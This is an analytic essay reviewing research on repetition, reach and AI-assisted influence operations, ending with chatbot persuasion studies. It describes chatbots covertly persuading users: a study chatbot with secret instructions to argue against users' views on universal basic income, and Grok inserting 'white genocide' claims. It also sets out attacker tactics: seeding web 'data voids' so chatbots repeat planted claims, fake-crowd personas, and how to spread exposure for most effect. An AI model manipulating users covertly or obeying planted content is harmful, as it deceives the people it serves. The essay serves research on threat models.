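*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) tested false headlines from the 2016 US election, laid out as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both later in the same session and a week afterwards. This happened even when the headline clashed with their politics or carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. But people still found most of the headlines hard to believe. In an earlier study by Pennycook and Rand, participants judged such headlines accurate only 17.8% of the time.

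In another experiment, with 409 people, Pennycook and colleagues found that repetition raised ratings of obscure trivia but not of absurdities such as "The earth is a perfect square". Researchers still disagree about whether absurd claims are exempt. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites later experiments that found an effect for highly implausible statements. A small effect is hard to detect if almost everyone chooses "definitely false". It would also be of little use to an attacker, because people who became slightly less sure that such a statement was false would still not believe it.

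Age makes some difference. Lyons (2023) used three nationally representative US surveys in which people rated real political headlines, half of which they had seen about two weeks earlier. Having seen a headline before had the strongest effect on people over 60, but the differences between age groups were quite small.

### How much each repetition adds

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, while a campaign slogan may reach the same person dozens of times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed 57 people trivia statements up to 27 times in one session. A week later, the participants rated the statements' truthfulness from 1 to 6.

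| Times shown | Average truth rating | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.52 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.06 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.15 |

The first showing added about as much as the other 26 together. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of encounters should add the same amount. A logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, but the gains seem to have shrunk even faster than that curve implies. If the final test counts as an encounter, the first doubling (from one encounter to two) added 0.62 points, and the almost four doublings from two encounters to 28 added only 0.61 in total.

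An attacker with a fixed number of exposures would therefore usually have more effect by showing a statement to many people than by repeating it to a few. On these figures, showing it once to each of nine people raises their ratings by a total of 5.58 points, almost five times the 1.14-point rise from showing it nine times to one person.

The experiment may understate the effect of repetition in ordinary life. Participants spent over an hour reading trivia on a screen, and boredom may have made the later repetitions less effective. Hassan and Barber also report preliminary results suggesting that repetitions work better when spaced out, as they would be in a real campaign.

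### From truth ratings to decisions

People can rate a claim as true without it affecting what they do. A voter might come to accept that a candidate once missed a tax payment, think no worse of the candidate and vote the same way. Repetition may even do no more than make a statement feel familiar when an experimenter asks for a rating. In that case, a false statement would have almost no influence until the person met it again and had to judge it.

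In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) tested whether exposure changes beliefs by checking whether people drew conclusions from statements they had merely read. Some participants read the false statement that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, in a quiz they knew would include false statements. Later they rated a new statement, that the race went ahead during both world wars. Reading a false premise made people more inclined to accept what followed from it and less inclined to accept true statements that contradicted it. Familiarity can't explain the second result, since it should make every related statement seem truer. The effect was barely distinguishable from zero in the first experiment but clearer in the second, so repetition probably changes some beliefs a little.

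Decisions are harder to shift. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,548 unvaccinated people in summer 2021. Some saw an invented headline against COVID-19 vaccines once, and others saw it twice, a few days apart. The second viewing raised the headline's average accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56 on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 3 meant "I don't know", so even people who saw the headline twice leaned, on average, towards thinking it false.

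Intention to get vaccinated was slightly higher, not lower, among participants who had seen the headline twice, though this could be chance. Among people who saw false headlines for or against vaccination, finding the headline accurate had almost no correlation with wanting the vaccine (−0.02). Most participants had probably made up their minds already, so false claims might do more damage when an issue is new. Two viewings of one headline are also a weak test of what months of exposure could do.

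Corrections can also change what people believe without changing how they plan to vote. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite work by Nyhan and others, who fact-checked Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks improved his supporters' factual knowledge but didn't change their opinion of him or their intention to vote for him.

### Wear-out, fatigue and backfire

Repeating an argument is different from repeating trivia, because people can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. In two experiments by Cacioppo and Petty (1979), people heard the same persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose between one and three hearings, then fell at five. In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts. The number of counterarguments fell and then rose, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. How well people remembered the arguments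 was unrelated to how much they agreed.

According to the university summary *Repeated Messages*, Cacioppo and Petty argue that moderate repetition gives people time to see the force of an argument. After that, people become bored or feel pressured, and they start looking for objections. This suggests that repetition should help strong arguments most. But *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments* reports three studies in which repetition made both kinds more persuasive to people who thought little about the content.

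Repetition can also expose the persuader's motive. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback inserted the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one to seven times into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. Repetition seemed to make the sentence more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which offset some of the gain in believability.

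Researchers worry that repetition over longer periods causes message fatigue, the exhaustion and boredom people feel when they believe they have had too many similar messages. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) links fatigue to messages that fail or backfire, though this could partly be because people who already dislike a message tire of it sooner. Exposure also doesn't reliably cause fatigue. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026) describes a survey of 601 Americans about vaccine messages, with 305 responses in a second wave. People who reported more exposure in the first wave tended to report less fatigue in the second.

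Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how many ads about distracted driving people saw each day for almost two weeks. The ads made people think more about the message and resist it more, and people's anger grew with further exposures. The ads did not produce fatigue or change attitudes.

Whether repetition helps can depend on the audience. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song (2023) repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. According to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, people with a favourable view of scientific authority found the messages easier to understand when they were repeated, and became more likely to support action. People with an unfavourable view found them harder to follow and more tiring, and became less likely to support it.

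Another climate study, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, seems to conflict with that result, but it measured belief in individual claims, while So and Song measured support for policies. A claim can come to seem a little truer to people even as they lose patience with the campaign behind it. This makes targeting more useful to attackers, because repetition may help their cause among sympathisers but hurt it among opponents. They may not need personal data to target people this way, since people already sort themselves by following partisan pages.

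### Repeated messages over several weeks

A real campaign lasts for weeks, and its influence depends on how quickly each message's effect fades and whether later messages add to earlier ones. Chu argues that experiments with a single exposure may underestimate the effect of political ads, because small shifts could accumulate into large ones. Baum and colleagues tested whether small shifts do accumulate.

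In the first experiment, people read an article against legalising marijuana formatted like Fox News, one in favour formatted like the rival channel MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.22 two weeks later. Participants could choose a second article in between, so the experiment doesn't show how long a single article's influence lasts.

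Two further experiments, about breaking up big technology companies, did not expose people to the message a second time. After watching an MSNBC clip, people wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies, out of nine, than a control group did. A week later the difference had fallen by about half, to 0.23. The effect of a Fox article on the same subject was almost gone after a week.

In the marijuana experiment, Baum and colleagues also compared one dose with two and found no reliable sign that two worked better. But they had at most 148 people for each combination of articles. Their 95% interval for two doses of Fox ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the initial effect of one dose, which is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

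Diminishing returns make this question hard to answer without a very large experiment. Suppose a second article adds a quarter as much as the first, or about 0.035 standard deviations. By the standard sample-size formula, an experiment would need roughly 13,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Earlier, smaller studies have had mixed results. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second partisan editorial had a further effect, though a smaller one than the first, and another in which repeated exposure had no further effect.

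The evidence that repetition is an underrated mechanism comes mostly from experiments in which people rated the truth of trivia and had no reason to resist. Repetition's effects on attitudes sometimes reversed or depended on the audience, and nobody has measured well how they accumulate. Repetition still belongs in threat models, and is most worrying when a false factual belief is enough to cause harm, as with a rumour that a polling station has closed. There is much stronger evidence for information density than for repetition as a way to change opinions on familiar issues.

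### What AI might change

Language models can reword a message at almost no cost, which could let a campaign repeat a claim without boring people. Rewording doesn't seem to weaken the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 when the claim was reworded with the same meaning, compared with 0.36 when it was repeated exactly. The 0.63 figure comes from only 16 estimates, and the difference could be chance.

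Advertisers have long varied their ads, hoping people will take longer to tire of them, and Schumann (1990) tested two ways of doing this. In *Fanning the flames or burning out*, people read a different threatening news story about climate change on each of three days, and their fear did not fade.

Even if AI rewording makes repetition less tiresome, the benefit may be modest. People can also tire of the subject itself, and new wording won't help with that. In Hassan and Barber's data, belief in a statement rose very little after nine showings, so making a twentieth showing bearable would add little. Rewording could matter more for arguments, since agreement in Cacioppo and Petty's experiments had begun to fall by the fifth hearing.

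AI could also make one source look like many. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour about a bank is as likely to be true as false, and that any person is twice as likely to pass it on if it is true. One post should raise the odds that the rumour is true from 1:1 to 2:1. Four obvious copies of that post should add nothing. But if all five posts seem to come from people who found out separately, the odds rise to 32:1, or a probability of 97%. People reasonably trust a claim more when several independent witnesses agree, even though they don't calculate like this. Repeating a claim through several apparent speakers might also avoid the suspicion that readers felt towards the microcredit founder.

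Both ideas are conjectures from research on human-written messages, not findings about AI. One reason to doubt them is that an eight-week experiment found no growth in chatbots' influence. Another is that networks of fake accounts have to get their posts in front of people, and five accounts can pass for independent witnesses only if the same person sees posts from several of them.

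## Does producing more content buy more influence?

Unlike propagandists, researchers who study repetition can make sure that people see every message. Language models have made messages far cheaper to write, but they haven't made people more willing to read them. The danger of extra content therefore depends on how much of it people see.

### Reach and persuasiveness

In December 2025 Ben Tappin, one of the Levers researchers, argued in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Two invented messages show what follows from this:

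very persuasive message, typical reach: 10,000 people × 3pp = 300 people persuaded

typical message, very high reach: 1,000,000 people × 1pp = 10,000 people persuaded

The first message is three times as persuasive, yet the second persuades 33 times as many people.

Public health researchers reached a similar view long before chatbots. Hornik (2002) argued that differences in exposure predict the success of health campaigns better than differences in the quality of their messages. Several large heart disease projects had produced inconsistent results, and Hornik suspected this was because too few people had seen or heard their messages often enough.

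Wider reach does little for a message that has almost no effect, though. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable US voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The campaign had a small effect on turnout, which the researchers could detect only because the experiment was so large.

Content that spreads more widely may also be less persuasive. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, Tucker (2012) randomly showed people either a product's video ad or an unrelated one, and found that the ads with the most views online did less to make people want the product. An ad that people share because it is outrageous or funny may not sell anything. This probably doesn't overturn Tappin's argument, because popular content reaches so many more people than ordinary content, but it makes view counts a poor measure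 of influence.

Reach can vary enormously without being under anyone's control, which is a harder problem for threat models. Lottery winnings vary far more than salaries, but that is no reason to buy lottery tickets. Tappin's argument shows that an attacker who gets high exposure gains a lot, but not that producing more content will lead to high exposure.

Posting more helps if every post has the same chance of going viral. Suppose one post in 1,000 gets a million views and the rest get 100 each. On average, 10,000 posts would then get about 11 million views. But if each post from an unknown account has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of going viral, 10,000 posts would average about 1.1 million views, nearly all of them from posts that flopped.

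The second case looks closer to reality. Guinaudeau (2025) analysed a very large random sample of US TikTok videos from October 2024 and October 2025, and found that attention was extremely concentrated on a few producers. Only 1% of the content was political, and it received 3% of the viewing. Guinaudeau also notes that short videos and recommendation algorithms let more producers reach an audience than before, so newcomers have some chance. Still, an attacker would usually gain more by getting one story repeated by an account with millions of followers than by opening a thousand accounts with none.

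### Russia's campaign in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, is the most closely studied case of mass-produced propaganda. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, it employed 400 people and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, or about two and a half items per employee. One person with a language model could now produce the agency's weekly output in a day.

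The operation reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone, according to the same source. But "reached" can mean that one post appeared once in someone's feed, so the figure doesn't prove that posting more increases influence. It matters more how often people saw the posts and who those people were.

For a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues worked out which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in the feeds of about 1,500 American Twitter users they had surveyed before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. The exposure fell mostly on strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and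 colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the electorate, but weaker evidence about the people with the most exposure. In a sample of 1,500, the top 1% is 15 people, too few to show whether heavy exposure changed anyone. The study also covered only Twitter and didn't randomise exposure.

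Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept that the operation had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow adaptation limited its reach, and that language models remove those limits. The figures don't clearly support the point about labour, since the operation reached an estimated 126 million people with only 1,000 items a week. Its posts mostly went to people who already agreed and had far more news to read from other sources, and automating the writing fixes neither problem. Their argument about adaptation is stronger, because a system that learned which communities were undecided could target them instead.

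### Flooding by states

Some governments publish in bulk without trying to persuade anyone. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from a local propaganda office in China and estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. The leaked posts mostly praised the country, its revolutionary heroes and the like. They mostly avoided arguing with the government's critics, although people had assumed that such commenters did so. The posts also came in bursts, often when officials feared protests. King and colleagues concluded that the government was trying to change the subject.

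Posts meant to distract needn't be believable or well argued, but there must be enough of them, at the right moment, to push other posts out of sight. The researchers estimate that roughly half of the fabricated comments went to government websites, and that the rest made up only about one in 178 posts on commercial platforms. Spread evenly over a year, those posts would hardly be noticeable, but 5,000 posts in one evening could bury a discussion of a factory leak on a town's forum.

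The study documents what the government did and when, but not whether people were distracted. China's government can also delete posts it dislikes and pressure the platforms, whereas a foreign attacker has to flood a forum that someone else moderates. AI removes the labour cost of flooding for both, but doesn't give the foreign attacker that control.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best direct evidence on what AI adds to a working operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. The site copied articles from partisan outlets almost word for word until 20 September, then switched to rewriting articles with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the change because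 the site's operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that described an article's tone as critical of US support for Ukraine.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. (Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.) It also covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their budget.

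AI probably increased the site's output because the site had run short of suitable articles to copy. Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, but only a few hyperpartisan outlets had the slant the operators wanted. The operators could use a model to add that slant to neutral or Russian-language reports, which gave them far more material.

But publishing more articles doesn't necessarily bring more readers, and the site had its biggest success with invented stories rather than its bulk output. It helped launder more than a dozen of these stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated one that claimed President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look real to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story. This evidence suggests that AI-written volume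 is useful for disguising a few carefully made falsehoods, while the exposure comes from people who already have an audience.

Cheap production also makes an operation harder to shut down. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operation quickly set up similar sites posing as newspapers in other American cities. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), an investigator at Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, said generative AI had also cut costs enough for many more firms to offer influence services.

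Adopting AI doesn't make an operation competent, however. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) describes a report by the analytics company Graphika on nine influence operations, some linked to China and Russia. All nine used generative AI, often badly. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people who make or combat political content in Taiwan and India. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes had obscured a more ordinary benefit of the technology, efficiency.

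### Fake crowds

Schroeder and colleagues fear coordinated "swarms" of thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and style. This would be more ambitious than publishing more articles on a website. The personas would join online communities, talk to members for months, test different messages and copy whatever worked. Because their posts would all differ, software that looks for identical messages would miss them. Members would see what looked like widespread agreement among independent people and adjust their own views to match.

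*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this question using posts from two real disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and one alleging a COVID-19 plot. ChatGPT reworded the posts, and 1,200 people saw either the identical copies that the campaigns had used, the reworded versions or unrelated posts.

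People who saw reworded posts estimated that more of the public agreed with the false story than people who saw unrelated posts did, but only by 1.7 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical copies raised the estimate by 1.2 points, but that increase and the gap between the two methods could both be due to chance. Neither method reliably increased belief in the claims. Reworded posts did increase belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but that comparison was unplanned and the result was barely significant.

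People who saw identical copies were less willing to share such a post than people in the control group, while rewording produced no clear drop. Software for detecting AI text also failed to recognise the reworded posts. AI may therefore help a fake crowd avoid putting people off or getting caught, but one brief session changed beliefs very little. Most participants already thought the claims were false, and many had probably heard them before. An experiment of this kind can't rule out that a swarm would change beliefs more if it spent months on an unfamiliar issue.

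Simon and Altay object to an earlier step in the argument. They say AI-written misinformation must exist, be seen and persuade before it can do harm, and the main bottleneck is being seen. People have limited time, and most get their political news from a few sources they trust. The internet already holds more low-quality content than anyone reads. Most exposure to it is among a small fringe who go looking for it, and existing writers can satisfy that demand with something as simple as a photo taken out of context. More supply would raise consumption only if some demand were unmet.

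This is a convincing reply to the idea that a flood of fake articles will sway ordinary news readers. It is less convincing against personas that join a gardening group and discuss only gardening until the election. The group's members aren't looking for misinformation, but they may come to trust the persona over time. Simon and Altay acknowledge that flooding is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how often AI personas will gain a real following. This could be measured, but Schroeder and colleagues only forecast it.

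Some content also avoids the bottleneck because it goes straight to a person. A reply to someone's post will usually have at least one reader. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts on Reddit didn't need followers because they replied to people who had asked for counterarguments. With direct messages and replies, ten times the output can mean nearly ten times the exposure, at least until the platform intervenes.

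Harassment is the extreme case. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could bombard a journalist or an election official with abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger. If 3,000 personas each send the target one message, the target can be driven to quit even if nobody believes any of them. The attacker still needs working accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms control access through authentication and verification, which they may tighten as AI improves. This kind of attack is therefore limited more by the supply of convincing accounts than by the supply of text.

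### Writing for machines

A page that no human visits can still influence people if a chatbot uses it. Chatbots learn from text collected from the web, and many also search the web before answering. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could fill the web with invented chatter that future models would be trained on. This route avoids the competition for attention because the user has asked for the answer.

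The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. By one estimate it produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites have few human readers. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

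Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that picture later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, often while debunking them. These references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered, and the researchers concluded that gaps in available information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

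Both figures can be right because they depend on the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already pushing, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted help spreading them. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. If 10,000 people ask about a claim, a 33% failure rate misleads up to 3,300 of them and a 5% rate up to 500, but for most claims the number of people who ask is unknown.

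The finding about obscure subjects also shows when this method should work. Suppose a chatbot bases its answer on the five most relevant pages it can find. A propaganda network may have written all five if the question is about an invented scandal involving a minor official, whereas its pages on the war in Ukraine as a whole compete with thousands of reports from established outlets. Researchers call this lack of other coverage a data void, and Simon and Altay say AI-generated content could have more impact there.

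An attacker may not need volume in a data void. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported spending 20 minutes on a fake article for his own website, which ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. One page was enough because nobody else had written about the subject. The same trick could spread a fake scandal about a local school board candidate.

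Organised campaigns have noticed that they can try to influence chatbots by publishing content. In a US filing from September 2025, the firm Clock Tower X, working for Israel's government, listed among its planned services websites and other content meant to shape how chatbots frame their answers. The contract shows that a client will pay for this work, but not whether it changed any answers. Millions of people now use chatbots to find election information, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), so the incentive to try is strong.

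An operation's influence on chatbot answers depends more on which subjects it covers than on how much it publishes. One more article on a well-covered war adds almost nothing to what a chatbot finds, but the first article on an uncovered subject may decide the answer. Threat models that count an operation's pages will therefore overstate the influence of a network that repeats familiar claims, and may miss a single page that is the only source on its subject.

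### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, Linzer and Harper (2025) noted in *Countdown to the Midterms* that people had billed 2024 as the year of AI elections, yet generative AI didn't cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared. They warned against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe for stability.

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026. Nieman Lab reported in November, citing Poynter, that they had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the ratio mostly reflects how rare the practice was then. The $187 million is also modest compared with total election spending, which Simon and Altay put at more than $15 billion for the 2024 cycle, including $1.35 billion on online ads with Google and Meta.

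The $187 million went to distribution, so it roughly indicates how widely the ads were seen, but not whether they persuaded anyone. It also doesn't measure uplift from AI, since the campaigns would otherwise have spent much of that money promoting ads made by people. Some of the AI ads only replaced stock footage with generated images, which is unlikely to change how a viewer votes, but others were deepfakes, which might.

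For an honest ad, AI mainly reduces production costs. Suppose a campaign has $1 million and normally spends $100,000 on filming and $900,000 on airtime. If AI cuts the cost of filming to $10,000, the campaign can spend $990,000 on airtime and get 10% more exposure at the same price per view. A $90,000 donation would buy the same increase, which is tiny compared with the differences in reach that Tappin describes.

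Researchers need to estimate the effect of deepfakes separately, not from spending totals, because deepfakes can show a candidate saying something that no honest ad could. They would have to show some voters a deepfake and others an ordinary attack ad on the same subject, then compare the two groups' opinions of the candidate.

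## How much of the laboratory effect survives in ordinary use?

A message changes someone's mind only if the person receives it and then accepts it. The political scientist John Zaller made this distinction in 1992. Researchers who pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot guarantee that everyone receives the message, so their results measure only acceptance.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked for a few rounds with a chatbot supporting a leading candidate in a coming national election. In the US, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These effects were generally larger than those researchers find for political ads,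 and Simon notes that people again seemed to be persuaded by relevant facts and evidence. The American effect may have been smaller because people had already made up their minds about Donald Trump. But every participant had agreed to the conversation, so the experiments can't show how many voters would have had one without being asked.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The owner of a popular chatbot can't make users discuss an election, but it could slip arguments into conversations about other things. This is called stealth persuasion, as opposed to overt persuasion, where the conversation is devoted to changing someone's view. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, clumsily did something like this when it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments.

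Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. For four weeks they did paid tasks, such as planning trips, with an ordinary chatbot so that they would get used to it and trust it.

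The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic like jobs or taxes. The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group did too, but also had one overt conversation about UBI at the end of the eight weeks. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

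UBI should have been a favourable topic. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to the unemployment their products might cause.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

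### Rare openings and weak arguments

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

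If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did encounter an argument should have moved about as much as people who had the overt conversation. One can't test this by simply comparing them with everyone else, because people who often ask a chatbot about money may differ from people who don't. Velez and colleagues instead divided the effect on the whole stealth group by the extra share of people who encountered an argument because they were in it:

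effect on those who encountered an argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The 0.51 is lower than 60% because it counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and because it is a difference from the other groups. The method assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never encountered an argument and didn't prevent anyone from encountering one. The published estimate, before rounding, is 0.068.

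| What the estimate covers | Effect on opinions (SD) |
|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion, whole group | 0.034 |
| Stealth persuasion, people who encountered an argument | 0.068 |
| Same, if an opening arose within 24 hours of the final survey | 0.14 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |

Rarity therefore halved the effect. Even without it, stealth persuasion would have achieved less than a fifth of what the overt conversation did.

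Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, but people in the stealth group might have read their last sentence about UBI weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimate was twice as high, at 0.14. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers ran it after seeing the results and participants' own behaviour determined who was in it.

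The arguments were also brief. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The study's figures imply that people who saw UBI mentioned had nearly four such conversations on average, so they read roughly 200 words of these sentences over eight weeks. That is almost as many as in the overt conversation, yet their views changed far less. The count leaves out sentences that argued about UBI without naming it, and the overt conversation probably had many more of those. Still, the result fits the Levers finding that dense argument persuades, and it is no evidence that passing remarks over several weeks can replace it.

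It is less clear whether more remarks would have increased the effect. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations under the secret instructions to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of the group with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings, but if every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, a difference the study was far too small to detect.

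Weak models don't explain the result. In a separate experiment on Prolific, one overt conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead. Before the main experiment began, the researchers also paid people on their own service to discuss social media with the chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions to be positive, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

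### What a company would risk, and what it could improve

Some users noticed. On a five-point scale, the stealth group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for being biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but they were earning money by using the chatbot, while ordinary customers could leave for a competitor.

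People recognised the overt conversation as persuasion far more readily than the stealth one, but it changed their minds anyway. A company that copied the overt approach would have a different problem, because users asking for help with something like a tax return don't want a debate. The researchers generated overt replies to the same real messages that had prompted stealth arguments, then scored both with a model trained on people's preferences. The model scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of cases.

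Velez and colleagues list some limits that could have raised the effect and others that could have lowered it. They studied one issue that few people feel strongly about, paid people to keep chatting and changed the service to create openings, all of which should have made persuasion easier than in a heated election. But they also deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained. They didn't use persuasion post-training, which made models considerably more persuasive in the Levers study, or bias the sources that the chatbot found on the web. Participants had known the service for only a month, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

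The average also combines two directions of persuasion. Arguments for UBI moved its opponents by 0.057 standard deviations, while arguments against it moved its supporters by only 0.022, perhaps because the case for a policy is easier to work into a chatbot's answers than the case against. A company promoting UBI would need only the arguments in favor, which had the larger effect. Whichever side a company took, it would have to put its arguments in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors could look for them.

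### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

A biased chatbot would have its best chance of influencing users when they bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published in October 2026 on 250,000 conversations Americans had with Claude in late September, shortly before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only 0.01% of conversations, or about 25. On the researchers' own service, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

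These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation could be much higher. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 40% chance of at least one about an election. The true share is probably lower, because political conversations cluster among people who follow politics closely. Those people are also the hardest to persuade.

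Requests for voting advice could be numerous even if they are a small share of chatbot conversations. If Americans had 100 million conversations with chatbots in a week and 0.01% included such a request, that would be 10,000 requests, many presumably from people who haven't decided. Results on stealth persuasion about one policy are a poor guide to how a biased answer would affect these users, because they asked the question and want an answer. Nobody has published a field experiment on such users.

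### Paying to start the conversation

Campaigns don't have to wait for voters to bring up politics, but they have to pay to reach them. In a framework for assessing the risks of persuasive chatbots, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, Zhongren Chen and colleagues compare methods by their total cost:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to receive the message ÷ share of recipients it persuades

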